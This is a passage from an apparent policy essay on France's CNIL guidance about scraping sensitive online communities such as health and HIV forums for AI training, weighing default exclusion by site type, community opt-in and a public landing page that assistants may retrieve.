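CNIL doesn't require developers to find every sensitive site among billions of pages, which they rightly say they can't do. According to Hogan Lovells, CNIL accepts that some sensitive data will get through despite precautions, as long as the developer deletes it once it finds out. One respondent to the consultation said that developers could not practically follow refusals written only in a site's terms of service. This is a good reason to exclude obscure communities based on the kind of site they are, because the developer then doesn't have to find or interpret a refusal.

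A company that follows the rules might also fall behind one that ignores them. This is a bigger problem for voluntary promises than for laws, which would bind competitors in the same market, though a developer elsewhere could keep scraping. Skipping health forums would probably be only a small disadvantage, since plenty of other writing about illness would remain.

Communities may object that the rules come too late. Many respondents told CNIL that people could not reasonably have expected AI training before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, though one thought they could expect it now. Excluding certain kinds of site, such as health forums, avoids this dispute because it doesn't depend on what members expect. For posts that developers already hold, only a duty to remove them would help.

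Some communities want developers to use their data, as the people behind StammerTalk did, and will object to being excluded without being asked. A rule that excludes communities by default should therefore let them opt in once their members agree.

People who haven't joined the HIV forum yet might have the most serious objection, because someone who has just been diagnosed may not learn that the forum exists if assistants never mention it. The operator could write a public page that describes the forum and explains how to join, and allow assistants to retrieve only that page. A newcomer would get the address without a summary of anyone's posts, but a parent looking for the teacher would get the address too.
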